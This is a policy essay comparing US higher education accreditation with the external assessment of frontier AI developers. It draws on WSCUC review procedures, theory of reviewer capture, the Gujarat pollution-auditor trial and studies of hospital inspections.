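# Higher education accreditation as a model for assessing frontier AI developers

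## How colleges are accredited and how AI developers are assessed

Colleges in the United States become accredited by showing a private agency, called an accreditor, that they meet its standards. The accreditor's member colleges fund it, and their staff make up most of its reviewers. Its decisions matter to the public because students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited colleges. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face no single review of this kind. They publish their own safety policies and reports on the risks of their models. Outside evaluators have begun to check parts of that work, and since March 2026 they have sometimes worked inside the developers' offices.

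In both college accreditation and the assessment of AI developers, the organization under review knows far more about itself than any outsider does, and the review begins with its own account. Veterans Education Success' *Understanding College Accreditation's Current Weaknesses Through an Historical Lens* (2026), a report from an advocacy group critical of the present system, explains the college side by treating education as what economists call a "credence good", whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it. By contrast, buyers can inspect some goods before they pay and judge others, such as a restaurant meal, after using them. The benefits of education take years to arrive, and a graduate who does badly cannot easily tell whether the college is at fault. Buyers of credence goods depend on the seller's honesty and on a third party's seal of approval.

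Outsiders who want to judge an AI developer have a related problem. They can test its models, but they see almost nothing of how the company uses and governs them internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risks depend on this internal use and governance as well as on the models themselves. Examples include what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) are allowed to do on the company's own systems, and whether anyone follows up when a monitor raises an alert.

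### One college's review

The WASC Senior College and University Commission, or WSCUC, accredits institutions that award bachelor's degrees and above. It once covered only California, Hawaii and several Pacific islands, but now accredits colleges anywhere in the United States and abroad. *What Commission Action Letters Reveal*, a paper from the higher education research organization Ithaka S+R, reports that WSCUC is the only accreditor with a complete public archive of its decision letters, which makes it the easiest to study.

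Pacific Union College, a nonprofit under religious control in Angwin, California, is one of WSCUC's smaller members. WSCUC's *Pacific Union College* page lists the equivalent of 882 full-time undergraduates and 13 graduate students, and dates the college's first accreditation to 1951. WSCUC renewed it in 2018 and again in June 2026. Accreditors call such a renewal a reaffirmation, and a college can expect to spend about two years on one, according to WSCUC's *2023 Handbook of Accreditation* (2023).

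The college first does a self-study, assessing itself against the accreditor's standards. WSCUC has four standards, with 41 criteria under them: mission and integrity, education and student success, resources and organization, and quality assurance. Some criteria are concrete, such as the requirement for independent financial audits without qualifications. Others leave more to judgment. For example, a college must show that its students "make reasonable progress" toward their degrees, but the criterion doesn't specify a rate.

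For every criterion, the college fills in a worksheet with links to evidence. It also writes a report of essays, typically 12,000 to 18,000 words and at most 75 double-spaced pages, in which it "should tell its story" through data and analysis. WSCUC wants few exhibits, only those the argument needs. The college's president signs a letter affirming that the information is accurate. At California State University, Fresno, 77 people in six working groups carried out this self-study, according to Fresno State's *Background for WSCUC Visit* (2025).

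A peer review team, whose members work at other colleges, then reads the report and the evidence without visiting. For example, a former chancellor of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the team that WSCUC (2026) sent to San Diego State University in March 2026. The team also included administrators from four other public universities in California, who worked in finance, student affairs, institutional research and academic programs. A WSCUC vice president accompanied them as staff liaison.

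Reviewers use the off-site reading to draw up questions for the visit. Western University of Health Sciences, which has campuses in California and Oregon, was reviewed in the same months as Pacific Union College. Its *WSCUC 2026 Special Visit Committee Meeting Summary Notes* (2025) record that the reviewers called its self-study "beautifully written" and named seven lines of inquiry, including the assessment of student learning, the governing board's accountability and the university's handling of data. The university had until January 21 to send more evidence. About 300 of its people had attended general training sessions by the end of October, and its committee had scheduled mock visits to both campuses for February, a few weeks before the real ones.

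The team visited Pacific Union College from March 3 to March 6, 2026. On such visits, reviewers meet people on campus and follow up on questions from their reading. They then write a team report with findings and recommendations, which WSCUC later publishes, and a confidential recommendation on the college's status. The college may respond to the report to correct factual errors or supply missing context. Pacific Union College sent its response on May 4.

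The commission, the accreditor's governing body of appointed members, makes the decision. Before it voted at its meeting of June 24 to 26, the president of Pacific Union College and six colleagues spoke with it about the visit. In a letter of July 9, WSCUC (2026) reported that the commission had reaffirmed accreditation for six years and lifted a notice of concern, a formal signal that a college risks falling below the standards. The commission commended the college on five points, including "visionary leadership", and required work on nine others. Several of these are financial. The college must raise revenue, cut expenses, reach higher enrollment targets and carry out an "aggressive debt reduction plan". Others are administrative, such as a handbook for the trustees and a dashboard of performance indicators. The last is to provide information on what its graduates go on to do.

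WSCUC grants accreditation for six, eight or ten years, and the college received the shortest term. Before its next full review, the college must submit progress reports on enrollment, deficits and debt in November 2026 and November 2027, and it will receive a special visit in spring 2028. The full review begins with an off-site reading in fall 2031.

Colleges that receive longer terms also face follow-up. Western University of Health Sciences received eight years (WesternU, *Celebrating Our Reaffirmation of Accreditation*, 2026), and it already has a committee preparing for a special visit in 2029. In February 2026, WSCUC (2026) gave Fresno State the full ten years after a shorter form of review open to high-performing institutions, but still asked for an interim report by March 2028 on budget planning, student services and two other matters.

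### From notice of concern to withdrawal

A commission that finds problems can respond in several ways without ending a college's accreditation. It can defer its decision, generally for up to a year, while the college corrects deficiencies or supplies information. WSCUC's handbook also sets out the following stronger responses, in order of severity.

| Action | What the commission has found | Time allowed |
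|---|---|---|
| Notice of concern | The college meets the standards but is in danger of failing one or more if current trends continue | Special visit, typically within four years |
| Warning | The college fails one or more standards | Two years |
| Probation | The college has significant issues of noncompliance | Two years |
| Order to show cause | Substantial noncompliance, or too little progress after at least a year on warning or probation | One year |
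| Withdrawal | The college is out of compliance, often after an earlier sanction | Takes effect on a date the commission sets, subject to appeal |

WSCUC uses the word "sanction" only for a warning, probation and an order to show cause. A college under any of these stays accredited, but any new site or degree program needs WSCUC's review, and WSCUC may demand extra reports and visits. An order to show cause means the commission has decided to end accreditation within a year unless the college can demonstrate why it should not.

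A sanctioned college must post the sanction on its home page and notify its students, and WSCUC publishes the letter and any related team report. WSCUC's *February 2026 Commission Actions* (2026) shows actions of differing severity from one meeting: probation for Life Chiropractic College West, an order to show cause for Pathways College, and a notice of concern and a deferred decision for Sonoma State University.

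The commission need not apply its sanctions in order. For unlawful or unethical conduct, it can go directly to an order to show cause or, in an extreme case, withdraw accreditation. When a sanction runs out and the college still falls short, the commission must withdraw accreditation unless it finds good cause for an extension of up to two years. The college has to show significant accomplishments and a plan for the remaining work, and by the end of the extension "mere promises of future action" do not count as evidence. Federal regulation also sets an outer time limit, which NWCCU's *Accreditation Actions Policy*, from the accreditor historically responsible for the Northwest, cites as the lesser of four years or one and a half times the length of the college's longest program.

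In WSCUC's published record, Pacific Union College never received anything more severe than a notice of concern, the lowest level of action. WSCUC issued the notice in February 2020, made a special visit in 2021, and voted to lift the notice in June 2026.

Withdrawal of accreditation matters so much because it cuts off a college's students from federal aid. Title IV of the Higher Education Act, the main federal law on colleges, makes accreditation a condition for students to receive Pell Grants (federal grants to students with financial need) and federal loans. Ithaka S+R's *Regional Accreditation Standards* puts the federal aid that depends on accreditation at more than $120 billion a year. Losing access to this aid would be "a death knell" for almost every institution, according to an earlier Ithaka S+R paper on quality assurance, which also noted that it happens rarely.

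### How a voluntary system became a gatekeeper

Accreditation began with high schools. According to Veterans Education Success, the University of Michigan started inspecting high schools in its state in 1871 so that it could trust their graduates' preparation. Faculty inspectors visited each year, and the university automatically admitted graduates of approved schools if their principal recommended them. The university ran and paid for the inspections itself because it depended on the results.

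Colleges then organized a similar system among themselves, except that the reviewers came from fellow members. The New England association formed in 1885, those for the Middle States, the North Central region and the South followed by 1895, and the last, in the West, formed in 1924. Membership was voluntary. It brought prestige and made it easier for students to transfer credits or enter graduate school, at a time when diploma mills operated alongside serious colleges.

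The federal government once tried to judge colleges directly. In 1911 Kendrick Babcock of the Bureau of Education classified them by how well their graduates handled graduate study. The plan to publish his list caused a political furor. President Taft ordered the bureau to withhold the list, and President Wilson let the order stand. After that, the bureau confined itself to publishing directories of colleges that others had approved.

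Accreditation became more important when federal student aid came to depend on it. The GI Bill of 1944 had paid about $14.5 billion for veterans' education by 1956, and poor vocational programs multiplied to collect the money. When Congress wrote a new law for veterans of the Korean War in 1952, it tied their education benefits to accreditation, relying on accreditors to judge quality because it had no agency to do so. The Higher Education Act of 1965 extended federal student aid well beyond veterans, and a formal federal process for recognizing accreditors followed in 1968. In 1972 Congress created what became the Pell Grant and opened the new aid programs to for-profit schools.

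By the late 1980s, fraud in the loan programs had become hard to ignore. Senate hearings under Sam Nunn documented accredited for-profit schools with unqualified instructors and recruiters who bused people in from homeless shelters to sign loan papers. The industry's trade groups ran the agencies that accredited those schools. Congress came close to cutting the link between accreditation and federal aid, but in 1992 it instead required accreditors to be "separate and independent" from such groups. According to Ithaka S+R, the same law required the Education Department to certify that each accreditor was capable of the work, and required accreditors to hold colleges to minimum standards in ten areas.

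### Who reviews the accreditors

A college's students can now receive federal aid only if its state has authorized it to operate, an accreditor has accredited it, and the Education Department has recognized, or approved, that accreditor. Ithaka S+R counted 38 recognized accreditors of whole institutions in 2024. Seven of them, the successors of the old regional associations, oversee more than 95 percent of students at accredited colleges.

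Recognition must be renewed every five years, through a procedure that resembles the one accreditors use for colleges. The agency assesses itself, the public comments, and department staff examine the file. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI) then meets and recommends whether to recognize the agency, and a senior department official decides. Federal rules list the subjects on which an accreditor must have standards, including faculty, finances, recruiting practices and student achievement, but let each accreditor decide what level is good enough. If an agency loses recognition, every college that relies on it loses federal aid. The department has rarely withdrawn recognition.

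In 2023 the senior official, in line with the advice of staff and NACIQI, found that WSCUC itself did not comply with 13 regulatory criteria and gave it 12 months to do so. In its letter closing the case, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) said that WSCUC had revised its policy so that visiting reviewers receive training in its standards, restricted its staff to the kinds of approval that regulation allows them, and removed improper limits on colleges' right to appeal. WSCUC had also supplied an explanation about one law school that it should have sent within 30 days of its decision.

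Staff and NACIQI both recommended renewal. Under Secretary Nicholas Kent agreed on March 16, 2026, almost three years after the original finding. He noted that two of the corrections had taken a "considerable period of time." Because the five-year term runs from 2023, the renewal lasts only until May 31, 2028.

### The parts of AI assessment

AI developers are assessed through separate documents and reviews, some voluntary and some now subject to law. No accrediting commission oversees them, and they follow no review cycle.

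A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks play the role that standards play in accreditation, except that the developer writes them. All three provide for some outside evaluation, but the wording leaves the company discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as committing to it "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

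A developer self-report is a document in which a company describes its own models' risks and safeguards. One common form is the system card, which usually accompanies a new model and describes the tests the company ran and the protections it added. A risk report is broader and presents the company's case about the dangers its models pose as a whole. Self-reports are the closest equivalent to a college's self-study, but developers have largely chosen what to cover and in how much detail, while a college responds to its accreditor's criteria.

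Outside testing is the most established form of independent review. A company gives an evaluator access to a version of a model, typically through an API, which lets the evaluator send inputs and receive answers over the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, have both tested models this way. Sometimes the version is unreleased, or lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests so that the evaluator can see what the model is able to do. This method gives evidence about the model but little about the company's monitoring, security or decisions, because the evaluator has no access to the company's internal systems.

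In a compliance review, a reviewer checks whether the developer did what its safety framework says. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test for dangerous biological knowledge before every major release. The reviewer would look for records that the company ran the test on the right version of the model, at the promised time, and acted on the result, whereas an outside tester might run the test itself. A peer review team does something similar to the compliance reviewer when it checks a college's worksheet against the evidence. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance with its provisions every year, and those provisions include publishing a framework.

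Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as a review in which independent evaluators receive employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. They compare it to the on-site inspection of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. METR carried out the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, conducted another at OpenAI that summer after a security incident. The chief executives of both developers have since committed to hosting more. It is still undecided whether assessments will happen once or continuously, whether they will be by invitation or unannounced, and whether their findings will be published in full, in summary or not at all.

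Accreditation and AI assessment are most alike in their early stages, when an organization describes itself and outsiders examine it. They differ most in the final stage, when accreditors vote on a college's public status, which affects its access to federal money.

| Part of accreditation | Nearest AI counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the accreditor writes | Safety framework | Each developer writes its own, though law now sets some common duties |
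| Self-study | Developer self-report | No common list of criteria from a reviewing body |
| Off-site review of report and evidence | Outside testing of models; document checks in a compliance review | Testing covers the model more than the organization |
| Peer review team from other colleges | Specialist evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research | Evaluators do not come from rival developers, so this is outside review more than peer review |
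| Campus visit | Embedded assessment | Few cases so far, and no regular schedule |
| Public team report and the college's response | Evaluator's report, where the parties agree to publish | No settled rule on publication, redaction or reply |
| Commission vote | None | No body decides a developer's overall status |
| Term of six to ten years, with follow-up reports | Annual audit under Illinois' SB 315; proposals for continuous assessment | No common cycle across developers |
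| Ladder of sanctions | None within the assessments themselves | Evaluators can report or escalate a concern but have no status to withdraw |
| Eligibility for federal student aid | None | No comparable public money depends on passing a review |
| Recognition of accreditors, with advice from NACIQI | Minimum conditions for embedded assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum | No established government process for approving evaluators |

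## Why reviewers may go easy: theory and experiments

A college accreditor depends on colleges for its income and its reviewers, and an outside evaluator of an AI developer depends on the developer for access. This dependence can lead to capture, in which a reviewer serves the interests of those it reviews, or of some other party, rather than the public's. Capture can happen without bribery, when everyone involved responds in ordinary ways to fees, colleagues and the consequences of a harsh verdict.

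### Fees, members and peers

The most direct pressure on reviewers to go easy is financial. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this pressure among pollution auditors hired by the Indian factories they inspect. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the factory's business the next year, and a reputation for leniency attracts other factories. If the auditor and the factory agree on the report's contents beforehand, the auditor can skip the measurements and charge less.

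A similar pattern may exist in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

College accreditors collect dues from all their members, so no college pays for a particular verdict. But an accreditor loses a member's dues when it withdraws accreditation, and one that upsets many members at once could lose much of its income. Critics accused ACICS, which accredited many for-profit colleges, of going easy on its members for this reason.

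Members can also influence the standards themselves. Most would like standards they already meet, and an accreditor's leaders need their cooperation. According to *Quality Assurance in U.S. Higher Education* (Brown, Kurzweil and Pritchett, 2017), WSCUC's 2013 redesign of its process was originally going to have colleges compare what they expect of graduates with a common outside framework. WSCUC scaled the plan back after leaders at many colleges objected that this would make institutions more alike and add to the burden of compliance. The objection may have been sound, but an accreditor has the same reason to give way when its members are wrong.

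Capture by members can make a reviewer too strict as well as too lenient. Established colleges gain when new competitors stay out, and their staff volunteer as the reviewers. Brown and colleagues report that a new institution can take five to ten years to win its first accreditation, and that critics blame the volunteers for blocking unfamiliar kinds of teaching. Senator Marco Rubio called the system a "cartel". So an accreditor that turns away many applicants may still be lenient with its existing members.

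Peer review adds a personal pressure. An administrator who visits another college knows that people from similar colleges will later visit hers, and she may one day want a job at one of them. Even a reviewer with no such worries may see a weakness as normal because her own college shares it. Some psychologists doubt that good intentions can overcome such ties. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and coauthors, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

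AI evaluators don't come from rival developers, so they have no future reviewers to please. But they work in a small field where people may move between evaluation and industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside audits of AI companies, recommends cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction.

### Choosing a milder reviewer

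The pressure to be lenient grows when the organization under review can pick its reviewer. Suppose two accreditors give colleges access to the same federal aid, but one is stricter. Colleges that expect trouble move to the milder one. The stricter accreditor then has a reason to relax its standards because it is losing dues, while the milder one has no reason to tighten its own.

Competition among accreditors can also raise standards. A strong college may want a demanding accreditor because employers or applicants respect its approval. But if approval is valuable mainly because it gives access to federal money, and every recognized accreditor provides the same access, a college gains little from choosing a stricter one. For most of the history of accreditation, a college's location largely determined its accreditor, though colleges have recently gained more freedom to switch.

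AI developers can already choose which outside evaluators to invite. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to keep companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.

### A penalty too large to use

Because losing accreditation is fatal for almost every college, critics cited by Brown and colleagues argue that accreditors have few ways to push a weak college to improve without removing it from the system.

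WSCUC's warnings and probations may not fully answer the criticism, because students at a college on probation keep full access to federal aid but would lose all of it if WSCUC withdrew accreditation. A commission considering withdrawal has to think about students halfway through their degrees and employees who would lose their jobs. It may well prefer to request another report and give the college another year. If the college's leaders expect this, the threat of withdrawal is much weaker.

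A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one if it is applied more often. In an invented example, a college can save $1.5 million over one review cycle by neglecting its academic advising, and reviewers have a 50 percent chance of noticing. In one system, the commission's only penalty is withdrawal of accreditation, which would cost the college $100 million, and the commission uses it in just 2 percent of the cases that reviewers find. The college's expected loss, which is the probability of the penalty multiplied by its size, is $1 million, less than it saves. In a second system, the penalty is a $5 million cut in aid, applied in 80 percent of the cases found, and the expected loss is $2 million, more than the college saves.

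| Invented figures | Withdrawal only | Moderate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that reviewers notice | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the commission then acts | 2% | 80% |
| Overall chance of a penalty | 1% | 40% |
| Cost of the penalty to the college | $100 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $2 million |
| Saving from neglect | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Net result of neglect | Gain of $0.5 million | Loss of $0.5 million |

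Although withdrawal of accreditation is a penalty twenty times larger, the college gains from neglect under the first system but not under the second. Withdrawal alone would deter the college only if the commission used it in more than 3 percent of the cases that reviewers find.

The threat is even weaker against a college that is already failing, which may be the kind students most need protection from. If the college has only $20 million to lose, the expected loss from withdrawal falls to $200,000, and the commission would have to act in more than 15 percent of cases to deter it.

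The calculation leaves out fear. A college president whose career would end with the college may give a 1 percent chance of closure more weight than the calculation does. The example also assumes that the moderate penalty harms the college. Statistical evidence is needed to determine whether a warning or probation causes a college to lose students or money.

### Procedures that change little

An organization can also satisfy a diligent reviewer without changing its work. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt offices, plans and procedures partly because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Because following them closely might interfere with the work, organizations often keep the formal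 structure separate from what they do day to day, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Close inspection could expose the gap, so organizations tend to avoid inspection and rely on people trusting one another to act in good faith.

A college seeking accreditation may write an assessment plan, appoint a committee to run it and show reviewers the minutes, while its professors teach as they did before. Reviewers can check the plan quickly but have trouble checking the teaching. Brown and colleagues report complaints that federal rules have turned accreditors into "box checkers" and that a review takes a college thousands of hours. Critics also say that a college may face no penalty if it reaches its next review without having carried out the plans from the last one.

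A developer's safety framework could become decoupled in the same way. For instance, an outsider can read a rule that staff must investigate every monitoring alert, but needs the company's internal records to learn whether staff follow it.

### The case for self-assessment

Accreditation still asks colleges to assess themselves. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made a serious general argument for this kind of oversight in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They pointed out that a regulator can tell firms which methods to use, but then it must know what works in each firm. It can instead set the results that firms must reach, but then it must be able to measure them. A third approach is to require each firm to study its own risks, write a plan and keep records that the regulator can inspect. Some food-safety rules, for example, require processors to identify the points where contamination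 could occur and to monitor them. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits fields in which firms differ greatly and results are hard to measure.

Colleges fit this description. A research university and a small religious college have different students and aims, and a single graduation target could reward them for choosing students who would have graduated anyway. Brown and colleagues point to evidence from the states. By 2017, 26 states had tied some college funding to results such as graduation rates. The sums were usually 1 to 5 percent of a college's budget, and studies found small changes in outcomes. Some studies also found that colleges became more selective and their student bodies less diverse.

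Brown and colleagues would therefore keep self-assessment but strengthen the standards, reviews and penalties around it. Colleges would still set their own goals and write plans to reach them, but they would also have to meet minimum levels of performance. Reviewers would check a few measures of student outcomes and finances every year, and each college's own goals every three years. They would compare each college with similar ones and publish graded results instead of a simple pass or fail. A college that kept falling short would first receive help. It could then face closer review, goals set from outside, loss of some funds, or loss of accreditation for some of its programs. The present system lacks usable penalties like the last two.

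The argument applies at least as well to AI developers. Their models and safeguards change within months, the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and the worst harms are too rare to count. A safety framework is the kind of management plan Coglianese and Lazer had in mind, and Illinois' SB 315 combines such plans with yearly outside audits.

The regulator relies on self-assessment because the firm knows more, but the firm can use that knowledge to mislead the regulator. Much therefore depends on whether the person who checks the firm's account has a reason to report accurately.

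### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite the system's strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical degrees and recertification every two years, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average. A proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800),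 so some auditors had probably not taken all their measurements. The regulator believed the reports were inaccurate and only skimmed them.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
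- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

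The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of these factories. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of the ordinary factories met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the backchecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as being within the limits.

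The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors at the reformed factories still placed 39 percent of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one. This makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest firms. In the smaller sample that has a backcheck for every reading, the within-firm difference was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

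The reformed factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also inflated the average effect. Capping their readings at a high level reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

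The way the regulator used penalties probably explains which factories reduced their pollution. It used its harshest measures, closure warnings and orders to cut off a factory's electricity, in fewer than 10 percent of cases in which pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases in which it was over ten times the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. Severe penalties can evidently deter polluters when a regulator is willing to use them, and accurate reports put the worst polluters at risk of those penalties.

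The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part. But reported pollution at factories in the reformed system jumped as soon as auditors' pay depended on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, since an unmonitored auditor could simply keep the money. They cite an earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

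By their rough estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They also caution that two years may be too short to see how people adapt. For example, the engineers who did the backchecks might in time begin to collude with the auditors.

### Assignment, payment and backchecks in other fields

College accreditation already has versions of two of the Gujarat reforms. The accreditor sends the review team, so a college cannot simply hire a friendly one, and all members pay dues into a common fund. The conflict of interest arises mainly because the accreditor depends on its members as a group for funding. The Gujarat results provide little evidence about how strong that conflict is.

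Accreditation has no routine equivalent of the backcheck. The Education Department reviews the accreditor's file, but it doesn't send a second team to a random fifth of the colleges to check the first team's conclusions. A second team could easily recheck facts such as whether a financial audit was clean or a program had the staff it listed. Whether students were learning enough would be harder to recheck, because two careful teams might disagree. Peer reviewers are also volunteers, so giving them a bonus for accuracy would mean starting to pay them.

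The assessment of AI developers is closer to the old Gujarat system. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give evaluators access to confidential information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. They call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

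AI evaluators may behave better than the Gujarat auditors did. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms competed for small jobs, largely on price. AI evaluation has a few specialist organizations, whose influence depends on being believed. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation does more to keep auditors honest when there are few of them. They add that recent American experience, including the failures of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, shows that reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

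Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder, because few organizations have the expertise and an evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. For complex work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning or rotating auditors for periods longer than a year. Backchecks look easier to adopt. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of safety tests, or reread a sample of monitoring alerts to see whether staff had handled them as the first evaluator reported. This would work for facts that leave a record, but not for an overall judgment that a model is safe enough to release, which can't be checked against a second measurement.

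In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution because a regulator acted on them. This last link is also weaker for AI, because the effect of an evaluator's report on a developer depends on whether managers, customers or officials respond.

### Deaths during inspection weeks

The Gujarat auditors made appointments, as college reviewers do, so factories could prepare. American hospitals offer evidence about surprise inspections. Hospitals need approval to receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people. Most get it through the Joint Commission, a private accreditor that makes unannounced visits every 18 to 36 months.

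Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, used these visits as a natural experiment. Patients don't know when inspections will happen, so those admitted during one should resemble those admitted shortly before or after it. They compared about 245,000 Medicare admissions during inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks on either side, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. The two groups had similar characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures.

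The 30-day death rate was 7.03 percent for patients admitted during inspections and 7.21 percent for those admitted at other times. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 800 admissions, though the margin of error allows for a gap of anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice that size. As a check, the study repeated the comparison with 1,000 random sets of inspection dates, and the fall in deaths on the real dates was larger than in 99.5 percent of them. The fall was greatest in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points. Death rates rose again after the inspectors left.

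The cause is unclear. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the specific problems they examined, including a common hospital infection and deaths after cardiac arrest. Staff may have paid more attention in ways those measures don't capture.

The result is encouraging because it suggests that outside scrutiny can change how people work enough to save lives, but it also suggests that inspectors see a hospital at its best. Barnett told a reporter that inspection week measures a hospital's capacity "to mobilize the troops" rather than its quality (*When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*, carried by Fox News).

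College reviewers have a harder task because the college knows the visit date far ahead and can schedule mock visits, as Western University of Health Sciences did. But a college can't raise its graduation rate or pay off its debt just for the visit, so short-term preparation affects interviews more than the parts of a review that rest on several years of data.

The same distinction could help evaluators of AI developers. Staff who know an evaluator is visiting may investigate alerts more promptly than usual. If the company keeps logs, the evaluator can also check how promptly staff investigated alerts in the months before the visit was announced.

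### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

The change during inspection weeks was temporary. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) looked for a lasting difference. About three quarters of American hospitals pay a private accreditor to review them, and state agencies inspect the rest. The study compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery.

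| Outcome, after adjustment | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues set a strict threshold for statistical significance in advance because they were testing several outcomes, and only two of these differences met it. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer medical readmissions, and their patients rated them slightly lower. The difference in medical deaths favored accredited hospitals but fell short of the threshold. They also found no consistent advantage for the Joint Commission over other private accreditors. One explanation they offer is that accreditors look mainly at structures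 and processes, and less at whether patients do well.

The Joint Commission rejected the study, and its objections appear in a column published by the American College of Surgeons, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019). The two groups of hospitals were very different. The Joint Commission accredited 403 hospitals with at least 400 beds and 216 major teaching hospitals, while the state-inspected group had four hospitals of that size and no major teaching hospitals. Large teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing records don't show how severe an illness is. The Joint Commission also argued that a difference of 0.4 points is not small, because it would amount to 12,000 fewer deaths across more than three million patients.

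The first objection is strong. Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, teaching status and patients' other illnesses, but statistical adjustment is unreliable when one group contains no comparable hospitals. They also point out that the bias could run the other way, because hospitals that choose accreditation tend to have more money. And the study compared two kinds of inspection, so it provides little evidence about what would happen to hospitals that nobody inspected.

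By contrast, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, covers 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found overall harm. The studies that linked accreditation to lower death rates came from only two programs, in the United States and Denmark, and several of them compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards to those that did not. Well-run hospitals may be better both at meeting standards and at keeping patients alive.

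Studies that follow the same hospitals over time can avoid part of this problem. The 2024 paper *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* tracked hospitals before and after accreditation against a comparison group. It reports no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety, although one measure of bloodstream infections fell. Deaths in hospital appeared to rise. The paper could not explain the increase, but considered whether newly accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients.

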